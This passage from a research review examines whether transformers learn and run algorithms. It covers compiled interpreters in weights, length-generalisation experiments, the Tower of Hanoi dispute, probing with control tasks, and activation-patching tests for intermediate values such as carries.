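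*In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves a similar result for numerical methods such as linear regression and gradient descent. Two attention layers with frozen weights can emulate any algorithm that a suitably chosen single attention layer could run. The prompt contains the algorithm's parameters, encoded so that the attention heads strongly favour the right positions. *DeepThink* (2026) describes the scope more narrowly, as approximate emulation of a finite library of algorithms. The weights are universal only for a class of algorithms, an accuracy and a number of combined operations that are fixed in advance.

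Such a model can run a procedure that its weights do not hold, just as a computer with a Python interpreter can run a program it did not come with. So when a model succeeds at a task that the prompt explains, its weights may not hold the procedure for that task.

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) reports a working interpreter that the company Percepta built into a transformer's weights. It runs programs in WebAssembly, a simple instruction language that C code compiles to. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues had already set a transformer's weights by hand to emulate a simple computer, but each instruction needed another pass through a loop. Percepta's model is an ordinary transformer with seven layers and a residual stream of only 36 dimensions, and it writes out its computation as tokens.

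To add 3 and 5, the program puts both numbers on a stack (a pile where new items go on top), adds them and outputs the result. The model writes out 3, 5 and 8, and records that these steps change the height of the stack by +1, +1 and −1. An attention head can find the current height by averaging these changes and multiplying by the number of steps. Here the average is 1/3 over three steps, so the height is 1 and the stack holds only the 8.

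Memory lookups use a neat piece of arithmetic. An entry for address $j$ has the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a search for address $i$ uses the query $(i, 1)$. The attention score is the sum of the products:

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

The score is largest when $j = i$. If we look for address 5 among entries for 3, 5 and 8, the scores are 21, 25 and 16. Each key has only two numbers, so it is a point in a plane, and the best match always lies on the outer boundary of the points. The program that runs the model can search this boundary without checking every earlier token, so it can carry out millions of steps. Tzamos reports that the model solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running an ordinary solver.

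This report's question is about language models, but Percepta's transformer is only an interpreter. Percepta generated its weights with a compiler instead of training it on text.

### Modules inside a language model

*Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes adding exact procedures to models that did learn from text. Papailiopoulos, who also worked on the looped transformers, had the coding agent Claude Code study the mistakes of small Qwen models. When the mistakes followed a pattern, the agent corrected them with a small module whose weights it wrote directly. It attached the module without changing the model's original weights, and kept it if the scores improved. The modules stay off until they are needed.

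A calculator module raised accuracy at multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. Other modules tracked states, solved logic puzzles or detected mistakes. Nine of them together raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 41% to 55%. Since the agent designed modules around failures on particular benchmarks, the calculator shows more clearly that learned activations can drive an exact procedure and use its result.

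The rest of the model still has to choose the right procedure and give it the right inputs. In *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024) attached a library of compiled programs to Llama 3.2 and trained the model to use it. This worked best for algorithms with few sequential steps. So even with a correct program in the network, the model did not always learn to use it well.

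### What training finds

Experiments on small transformers show that the procedure a transformer learns can be very different from one it could represent. Shaw and colleagues wrote two programs for deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. The first passes a running answer from left to right and needs only 7 rules, but it takes more layers for longer strings. The second counts the ones and looks up whether the count is odd. For strings of up to 20 digits, it needs 31 rules but only one layer.

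They then trained transformers on strings of up to 20 digits. The trained networks behaved like the second program. They could handle some longer strings, but failed when there were more ones than they had seen in training, as a table with no entries for larger counts would. Training seems to have favoured the shallower program over the one with fewer rules. (A related conjecture, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), links short RASP programs to success on longer inputs; see the section on answers to new inputs.)

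Weiss and colleagues saw something similar with sorting. Their RASP program needs two layers, but trained transformers with only one layer reached 99% accuracy. The transformers appeared to count how often each symbol occurred, which works because the alphabet was small.

Liu and colleagues had more success training transformers, using up to 16 layers and sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences. There were far too many sequences for the network to have memorised them. But on the light-switch problem, accuracy fell when the sequences were longer than those used in training or had a different share of presses. Networks stayed accurate if they learned to write out each state and their attention was biased towards recent tokens.

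The constructions show that a transformer can hold a procedure. Within one forward pass, the procedure has to fit into a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes out its steps can carry out much longer procedures. In each construction, though, a person, a compiler or an agent put the procedure into the weights, so the constructions are not evidence that training on text puts one there.

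## What answers to new inputs can show

The simplest way to check whether a model has learned a procedure in training is to test it on questions that weren't in its training data. Correct answers alone can't prove that it has, though, because a lookup table could hold the answers to any finite set of questions, as Yetman points out.

This objection gets weaker as the number of possible questions grows. There are about 5 billion pairs of numbers below 100,000 (counting 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 as one pair), and each sum takes almost 18 bits. Storing them all would take about 88 billion bits, three times what a model with 8 billion weights can hold at the storage rate Morris and colleagues measured. If such a model relied only on stored sums, it would fail most questions on a random test.

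A high score therefore rules out a table of whole answers, but not a collection of partial rules that each cover many inputs, because a random test can miss the inputs on which those rules fail. In 381 + 619, for example, the carry from the ones column travels through two columns that each sum to 9. Only about one random three-digit sum in 220 has a carry like this, and each further column makes it ten times rarer, so a model that loses long carries would pass almost any random test.

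Researchers learn more from questions on which rival methods disagree, which they can create by altering a familiar rule, for example. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every shift, but a shift of 13 is far more common in text than any other. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) cites McCoy and colleagues (2024), who showed that this imbalance biases how models encrypt text. A model that ran the procedure equally well for every shift would not have this bias. Researchers can also compare a model's wrong answers with those a method predicts, such as the 85 that column addition without carrying gives for 36 + 59.

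### Longer inputs

The most common test uses inputs longer than any in training. A transformer's weights are the same for every input, so if it has learned a rule that doesn't depend on length, the rule should also work on longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* illustrates this with counting. Given 2 and 5, a network has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. One rule determines every token: write the start number, then keep writing the last number plus one, and stop after the end number. Small transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100.

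The researchers conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on a task is likely to succeed on longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer could solve the task at every length.
- The solution is a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP language described earlier.
- The training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

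RASP-L allows only small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. The reason for this restriction is that a way of encoding 20 positions that makes halving easy may not work for 50. The idea behind the conjecture is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. The researchers offer it as a way to predict results and do not claim that the trained weights match the program's. (The section on recovering a whole program covers networks from which researchers have extracted readable programs.)

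They tested seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | Almost perfect at twice the training length |
| Finding the most common symbol | Yes | Trained up to length 10, about 50% right at length 60 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | Yes | Trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | Trained up to length 35 or more, strong at 50 |
| Copying, symbols repeated | No | Failed |
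| Addition | No | No better than chance at five tokens longer |
| Parity (is the number of ones odd?) | No | No better than chance at five tokens longer |

The two copying tasks differ in whether letters repeat, and this small change affects how the network can copy. To copy "acdb", an induction head can find the most recently written letter in the original string and copy the letter after it. In "abaab", "a" can be followed by either "a" or "b", so the network has to keep track of its exact position in the string.

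This division is weaker evidence than it looks. A task counts as hard if the researchers could not write a short RASP-L program for it, and they designed RASP-L to exclude operations they expected transformers to find difficult. Their other experiments are more convincing because the researchers used the conjecture to predict which changes to a task would help.

Ordinary addition is hard because the network has to match up digits using arithmetic on their positions, and has to write the leading digit before working out the carries. The researchers therefore labelled each digit with its place and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9". Once the training numbers had more than 40 digits, most networks got 50-digit sums right, including sums with the longest possible carries. With labels but no reversal, the networks handled longer random sums but failed on carries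 longer than those in training. They learned to handle these too when the training data contained many more long carries. Writing down the running state helped with parity. But written steps can also make a task harder. When the task was to find the most common symbol, a natural-looking set of steps lowered accuracy, as the conjecture predicted.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer starts training with a chaotic mixture of many computations. The experiments also used small networks trained from scratch on one task, so they provide little evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text.

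Failure on longer inputs is hard to interpret. Without labels, the addition networks failed as soon as the numbers got a little longer. The same kind of network succeeded with labels, so the networks without them may have struggled to find the right digits rather than to add them. A network can also fail because of how it encodes positions. These networks learned a separate vector for each position, so training on only the early positions would have left the later vectors untrained. The researchers avoided this by shifting the examples along the whole input window.

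### Learning a program from its source code

Training text usually contains both procedures and worked examples, so it is hard to tell which a model has learned from. Cook and colleagues separated the two. They generated 1,000 short Python programs that each turn one whole number into another, and gave them invented names. One program, Blaankle, doubles its input and drops any minus sign, so it turns −7 into 14.

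In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights in two stages. The first stage used the source code of 100 programs, along with 90 word problems about each program and the answers. The second used the source code of another 100 programs but included none of their outputs or any answers. Each program appeared 30 times, with the same code but different wording around it. The researchers then gave the models ten word problems about each program in the second group, which the models could not answer by recalling outputs from training.

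The models with 3 and 8 billion weights gave the right output directly often enough to show that they had learned something from the code. The smallest model could hardly do this at all. Writing out the steps made the answers more reliable, and accuracy fell less steeply as programs got longer than it did with direct answers.

The gap was wider when a program combined two others that the model had learned separately. The Llama models never managed these without written steps, and only sometimes with them. GPT-4o solved some directly, although it did much better when it wrote the steps out. (The researchers could only reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so they can't be sure that it did no hidden extra computation.)

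Several controls help to show where the ability came from:

- **Code or prose.** The researchers replaced the code with an exact description in English, such as "takes an input value, doubles it, and then returns the absolute value". The 8-billion-weight model learned much less from this.
- **Order of training.** When the source code came first and the practice with answers came later, ordinary training mostly failed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct attempts, worked so much better that the smallest model overtook the largest one trained the ordinary way.
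- **Familiar programs.** The team repeated the experiment with 600 real programming problems from the site Leetcode. Accuracy on the programs without answers jumped after the first stage, before the models had trained on their code. The models had probably met these programs in their original training, so only the smaller gain after the second stage is evidence of learning from the new code.

The team also altered some familiar rules. In one invented cipher, the shift grows by one with each letter, so with a starting shift of 3, "cab" becomes "feg". GPT-4o could not use these ciphers at first, but after training on Leetcode problems and then on the ciphers' source code, it could encrypt text with reasonable accuracy. A second copy of GPT-4o was trained on worked examples in which most shifts were close to 13. At its best it was more accurate than the copy trained on code, but its accuracy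 varied much more from one shift to another. The code-trained copy's more even accuracy is what we would expect from a model that applies a general rule.

Cook and colleagues conclude that models acquire reusable algorithmic abstractions from code. Their experiment is strong evidence that the models didn't just store answers, but it doesn't show what they stored instead. A model might have turned each program into a separate mechanism. Or it might have stored the program as text and applied a general ability to follow code, as an interpreter does. In Dennett's terms, it would hold the procedure tacitly in the first case and explicitly in the second. A model that writes out its steps can recite the code and follow it. A model that answers directly has to retrieve the program and apply it inside the forward pass, but its answer doesn't show how it does this.

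*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models trained further on invented algorithms written only in Python could apply what they had learned in other programming languages. The models must therefore have learned something more general than the Python text. Neither experiment shows how often this happens in ordinary training, where models are trained on far more material and nobody controls which procedures come with examples.

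### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. With $N$ disks this takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

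Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models from early 2025 on this puzzle and three others. The models had to write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit.

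The Apple researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve. It also did not improve on a puzzle with a less well-known solution, which involves swapping two rows of checkers. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment was at fault. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes Lawsen as having intended it as "obvious satire". The reply nevertheless identified a serious mistake, which was that the researchers had counted the models as failing cases of another puzzle that have no solution. In that puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, which is impossible with six or more pairs if the boat holds three people.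 Apple's revised paper drops the impossible cases, but points out that the models already did badly with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks would need roughly 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The revised paper drops puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen suggests instead that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, since some outputs included statements to that effect. Stopping early can't explain mistakes in the moves they did write. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

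Shorter answers did not remove the problem either. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test, and The Decoder reports that the team split the puzzle into smaller tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This worked reasonably well with up to seven disks, but performance collapsed at eight.

In Lawsen's own experiment, several models wrote a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They were very accurate, though there were only a few trials. But such programs are common in textbooks, and the computer running the program would make the 32,767 moves, not the model. The result shows that the models could state the procedure, which nobody disputed, but not that they could carry it out.

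Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* sided with Apple but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. If someone who had just heard the method explained went wrong at move 40, we would usually assume that they had lost their place, not that they lacked a method.

### How small errors can look like a collapse

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that something similar happens in language models. On a long, repetitive task, the model's attention falls slightly on tokens that it should ignore. These small errors add up until they push the output onto a wrong token. Because the tokens are so alike, the errors tend to go in the same direction and grow faster than independent ones would. For a task of length $c$, their formula for the accuracy is

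$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

where $r$ is the noise rate, $q$ is roughly the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong, and $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ are the complete and incomplete gamma functions. If $q$ is 2, this simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table applies this version to the Tower of Hanoi and compares it with independent slips. Both columns assume 95% accuracy with five disks.

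| Disks | Moves | Independent slips | Errors that add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |

Errors that accumulate can explain why accuracy collapses by eight disks, but independent errors can't. Every row uses the same method, so a sudden drop in accuracy does not show that a model has no procedure.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. All three models followed the predicted curve. This is good evidence that a fixed procedure with noise can produce the collapse, but not proof that it did so here. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, and Raju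 and Netrapalli got fits about as good when they assumed that the errors were uncorrelated.

One of Apple's results is also hard to explain in this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but with 12 disks it made an error before move 50. The first 1,023 moves of the standard solution are the same in both cases. A model running that solution should not have failed earlier with 12 disks, unless the prospect of a longer answer changed how it worked.

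*LEAD* (2026) locates errors by giving models the optimal strategy and asking them to write both the move and the resulting position at every step. This shows whether a model chose the wrong move or chose correctly and then recorded the wrong position. In another version, the model gets only the current position and makes a single move. If it can do this reliably but fails on the full sequence, it has the rule but loses track of the position.

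The 2025 scores no longer describe the best models. Frontier models can now write valid plans of several hundred steps, and they beat specialised planning programs on some difficult planning benchmarks. But models can still make errors on longer problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and found that accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain difficulty. The newest models tested, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, are about a year old.

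A model that follows a real algorithm can still get sharply worse on larger problems if it has a small chance of error at each step. Utsho and colleagues take the sharp drops as a sign of heuristics because they expect such a model to get worse gradually, but their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi gives a sharp drop. Like Sinha and colleagues, they multiply the chances of getting each step right, which gives $p^{2^N-1}$ for $N$ disks if the chance is $p$ for every move. At 99.9% per move, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 77% with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

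Even perfect answers at every length would not show which procedure a model runs. A model that passes carries from column to column and one that finds them all at once would both answer 4004 to 2748 + 1256. We can sometimes learn more from errors. When Raju and Netrapalli asked for ordinary sums, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 followed the formula, but that of Gemini 2.5 Pro varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When they had the models split the numbers into digits and follow a set procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy followed the formula too. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it had been using different algorithms for different lengths. Its answers are evidence against a single method with a constant level of noise, but to identify the methods it did use, we would need access to its activations, which Google does not make public.

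## Whether intermediate steps can be read from activations

If a model runs column addition inside a forward pass, the carried 1 in 36 + 59 must be somewhere in its activations. But the activations are thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of them, if any, encode the carry. Researchers usually look for such a value by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts the value from the activations.

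### How a probe works

To look for the carry, a researcher gives the model several thousand sums, records the residual stream at the "=" position after a chosen layer, and labels each recording "carry" or "no carry". The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the recording $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$w \cdot x + b$$

If the total is positive, the probe predicts "carry". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on most of the recordings and does not change the language model's weights. The probe's score is the share of the remaining recordings it classifies correctly. Because 55 of the 100 pairs of last digits produce no carry, a probe that always predicted "no carry" would score 55%, so only a score well above that is evidence that the carry can be read from the activations. Some probes have one or two hidden layers, which let them detect more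 complicated patterns.

Probes can also look for quantities used in other procedures. *Solving a machine-learning mystery* (Zewe, 2023) describes a transformer that Akyürek and colleagues trained to continue number patterns from examples. If the examples pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, the solution is to multiply by 3. The researchers could recover the solution from the transformer's hidden layers, although the prompt contained only examples.

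A probe can score highly by computing the value itself, so a high score does not show that the model computed it. Suppose the stream holds only the last digits of the two numbers being added, as plain numbers. A linear probe can give each digit a weight of 1 and use −9.5 as its constant, so that a positive total means "carry" and a negative total means "no carry". The total is 6 + 9 − 9.5 = 5.5 for 36 + 59, and 6 + 2 − 9.5 = −1.5 for 36 + 52. This probe predicts every carry correctly, though no layer of the model has added the digits. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

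### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the same probe a second task that the model can't have learned. Their probes used activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. No rule connects the words with these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They call the difference between the probe's scores on the two tasks its selectivity.

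| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's 97.3% on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the other two probes' similar scores, because the large probe can memorise almost any set of tags. Selectivity also ranks ELMo's layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may be due to word identity being easier for a probe to read there.

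*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score reflects only the probe. Its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers suggests that the activations may also affect the score, since random tags are easier to memorise when the activations identify each word clearly.

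A bigger problem for algorithms is that control tasks, which catch probes that memorise, can miss a probe that calculates the intermediate step itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property. The probe that adds two digits is a counterexample. If we gave each of the hundred pairs of last digits a random label, this probe would get many of them wrong, because it can add but lacks the capacity to memorise the labels. Its selectivity would therefore be high, even though it computes the carry itself.

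A control is more useful when it targets the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state from a chain of thought would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. Guessing would score 0.5 on this scale, and perfect prediction would score 1.

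### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for the possibility that a probe does the calculation itself. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers. Their version has no loops or conditions, only five instructions: move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up.

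They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. Each training text showed five starting grids, each paired with the grid the program turned it into, followed by the program, but never the grids in between. They trained a transformer with 350 million weights from scratch to predict the next token in these texts. They then gave it 10,000 new sets of grids and counted how often it wrote a program that produced all five results.

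For the first half of training, the model got about 10% right and often wrote the same program over and over. In the third quarter, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, accuracy climbed to 92.4%.

Keeping track of the robot would help a model write a correct program. Jin and Rinard recorded the activations as the model wrote each instruction, averaged them over the layers, and trained probes to predict which way the robot would face after that instruction, how far it would be from its starting point, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The probes' combined accuracy was lowest in the middle phase. From then on it rose almost in step with the share of correct programs, and ended at 63% for a linear probe and 82% for one with two hidden layers.

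But the activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to follow the instructions. If so, a new probe should learn to follow them equally well when they have different meanings. Jin and Rinard tried two sets of meanings. The first ("flip") swaps left and right turns. The second ("adversarial") reassigns all five instructions, so that, for example, "turn right" means "move forward" and "move forward" means "turn left". If a robot facing north runs the program "turn right, move forward", it normally ends up one square east, facing east. Under "flip" it ends up one square west, facing west, and under "adversarial" it ends up one square north, facing west.

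They worked out where the robot would have been under each set of meanings and trained new probes to predict that position from the same activations.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the real meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations hold more than a list of instructions. That seems right, but the table also shows how much a probe can do by itself. The largest probe reached 76% with meanings the model was never trained on, so only the six-point gap between that and its 82% with the real meanings is evidence of something the model computed.

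The gap is also hard to interpret. Reassigning all the meanings makes the robot harder to follow, because four of the five instructions now turn it instead of two. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, because it mirrors the robot's path unless an obstacle gets in the way, but there the gap is only 2 to 6 points. The gap also shrank to less than half a point when Jin and Rinard blanked out the finished grids and had the model process existing programs. The model had never seen blank grids in training, so it may have tracked the robot less well. But the finished grids show where the robot ends up under the real meanings, and a probe could have used that information when the grids were visible.

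They also checked whether the model might be recalling grids from its training data. That data included no results of programs with fewer than six instructions, yet the largest probe read the robot's direction about as well after one to five instructions as after six. The probe's accuracy on position fell steadily, from 93% after one instruction to 75% after five, as we would expect if small tracking errors built up. A linear probe read direction better after six instructions than after five (60% against 52%), so the model probably recalled some of its training data.

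In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard calls it an open question whether the model uses its internal representation of the robot to solve the puzzles. The results are consistent with the model doing so, but he and Jin did not design their experiments to test it. Jin adds that the programming language was very simple and the model relatively small.

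### Rebuilding the activations from symbols

A probe extracts one value from the activations without accounting for the rest. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) instead try to rebuild the network's whole vector from a symbolic description of the input, using their method DISCOVER.

The paper's running example is a small recurrent network that reads a list of letters one at a time and encodes it as a single vector. A second part of the network, the decoder, then uses that vector to write the list backwards, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. All ten trained copies of the network reversed every list in the test set. The vector must therefore encode which letters occur and where, but its numbers show no obvious pattern.

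DISCOVER treats the list as letters paired with positions. Each letter has a vector $f$, each position has a vector $r$, and the formula for the whole list is

$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, so (2, 3) and (1, 4) give 2, 8, 3 and 12. Multiplying each letter's vector by a vector for its position gives Q M Z and Z M Q different totals, whereas adding the letter vectors alone would give them the same total. $W$ and $b$ can stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers fit the letter and position vectors, $W$ and $b$ so that the formula's output matches the network's own vectors as closely as possible. They then give the decoder the formula's vector in place of the network's and count how often it still writes the whole list correctly.

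The researchers have to choose how to describe a letter's position. In Q M Z C, for example, Q is first from the left and fourth from the right. When they used both numbers, the decoder was at least 99.98% accurate in all ten copies. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. The poor results from the left show that the formula can't fit just any description. However, a description that works may contain more information than the network does. For example, the decoder would also be accurate with both numbers if the network counted only from the left.

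McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. The tasks included sums such as 7 + −6 * 3, syllogisms with four possible conclusions, and predicting what a short Python function does to a list of letters. In every layer, they replaced the vectors of all tokens that differ between questions. The best descriptions used roles specific to the task, such as "second letter of the list called x", and treated each token's vector as encoding the earlier tokens as well as the token itself. With these descriptions, GPT-OSS stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task, with the largest loss on arithmetic. Editing one part of a description also changed the answer as expected in about 90% of cases on average (the next section covers tests of this kind).

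This is good evidence that the model keeps its inputs in an orderly form that it can use. But the description includes only the numbers and signs in the question, so it leaves out −18, the intermediate value in 7 + −6 * 3. The formula adds separate contributions from the −6 and the 3 and has no term for their product. Since GPT-OSS still got nearly all the answers right, it could apparently work out the product afterwards, at the positions where it writes the answer. DISCOVER therefore shows how the model stores the question but doesn't identify the algorithm it uses to answer it. McCoy and colleagues leave the questions of how networks build these vectors and how later parts process them to future work.

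In another test, the researchers fitted the formula without certain pairings, such as a particular letter in third place, and checked whether it could predict the vectors for those pairings. For all the GPT-OSS tasks except, again, arithmetic, it did much better than would be possible in a system without reusable parts. The model may therefore not combine numbers and positions in the same systematic way.

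### A carry that nothing reads

A model may not use a value even if it computed that value itself. For example, a small network might add by combining an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit. Its first layer could write the estimate, the last digit and the carry to the residual stream, while its second layer reads only the estimate and the last digit.

| Sum | Estimate | Last digit | Carry | Answer |
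|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 92 | 5 | 1 | 95 |
| 36 + 52 | 87 | 8 | 0 | 88 |

The carry might be left over from earlier in training. A probe could read it perfectly, and no control task would reveal a problem, because the first layer computes it. But if we change the carry in the first row from 1 to 0, the network still answers 95, whereas a column adder would answer 85, so the network is not running column addition.

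Trained networks show the same gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on tasks that either did or did not require a property such as a verb's tense, and probes read the property about equally well in both cases. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could often recover a concept's broader category from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions it found had only a weak influence on the words the model predicted. Both measures were relatively high for two Llama models, so the gap varies between models.

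A probe can also point to the wrong part of the activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and removed different sets of them from the model. Removing the features that best matched the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing a set chosen partly by how active the features were. For arithmetic, *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) cites work that recovered candidate intermediate values but did not find the network transmitting them along the routes tested. The network may have transmitted them along other routes or not at all.

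*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the same parts did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. A search for the carry that used only probes could therefore miss activations that affect the answer and select some that don't.

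## Whether changing internal values changes the answer as the algorithm predicts

The small network at the end of the last section held a carry that it never used, and only changing the carry revealed this. Researchers use the same idea to test for algorithms in general, by changing an intermediate value inside a network and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

### Borrowing a value from another run

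Researchers don't know in advance which pattern of activations represents a carry of 0, so they copy the pattern from another run. Suppose we suspect that certain neurons encode the carry. We run the network on a source input that has no carry, such as 41 + 22, and record those neurons' activations. Then we run it on a base input that has a carry, such as 36 + 59, replace the same neurons' activations with the recorded values, and run the later layers as usual. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

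We then make the same change in the algorithm. Column addition on 36 + 59, with the carry from 41 + 22, gives 85. If the network also answers 85, the two match. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which they match. (Sasaki and colleagues used percentages of this kind when they tested how models compare 110 cm with 1.2 m.) We need to compare the score with a baseline, since many swaps should not change the answer. If half the sources have the same carry as the base, a network whose answers never changed after a swap would still score 50%.

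To run the test, we also need an alignment map, which specifies which activations correspond to which variable of the algorithm. In the simplest case it is a list of neurons for each variable. If the network and the algorithm match under every intervention we allow, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

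Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ gives the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. So we should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate its final state, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. In practice, researchers swap in only values that real inputs produce, and usually compare only the final answers.

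### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists test abstract thought with a task in which the subject decides whether two pairs of objects are alike. The pairs are alike if both contain matching objects or if neither does. For example, two circles and two stars are alike, and so are a circle with a square and a star with a moon. Two circles and a star with a moon are not alike. One algorithm for this task checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether those two results agree.

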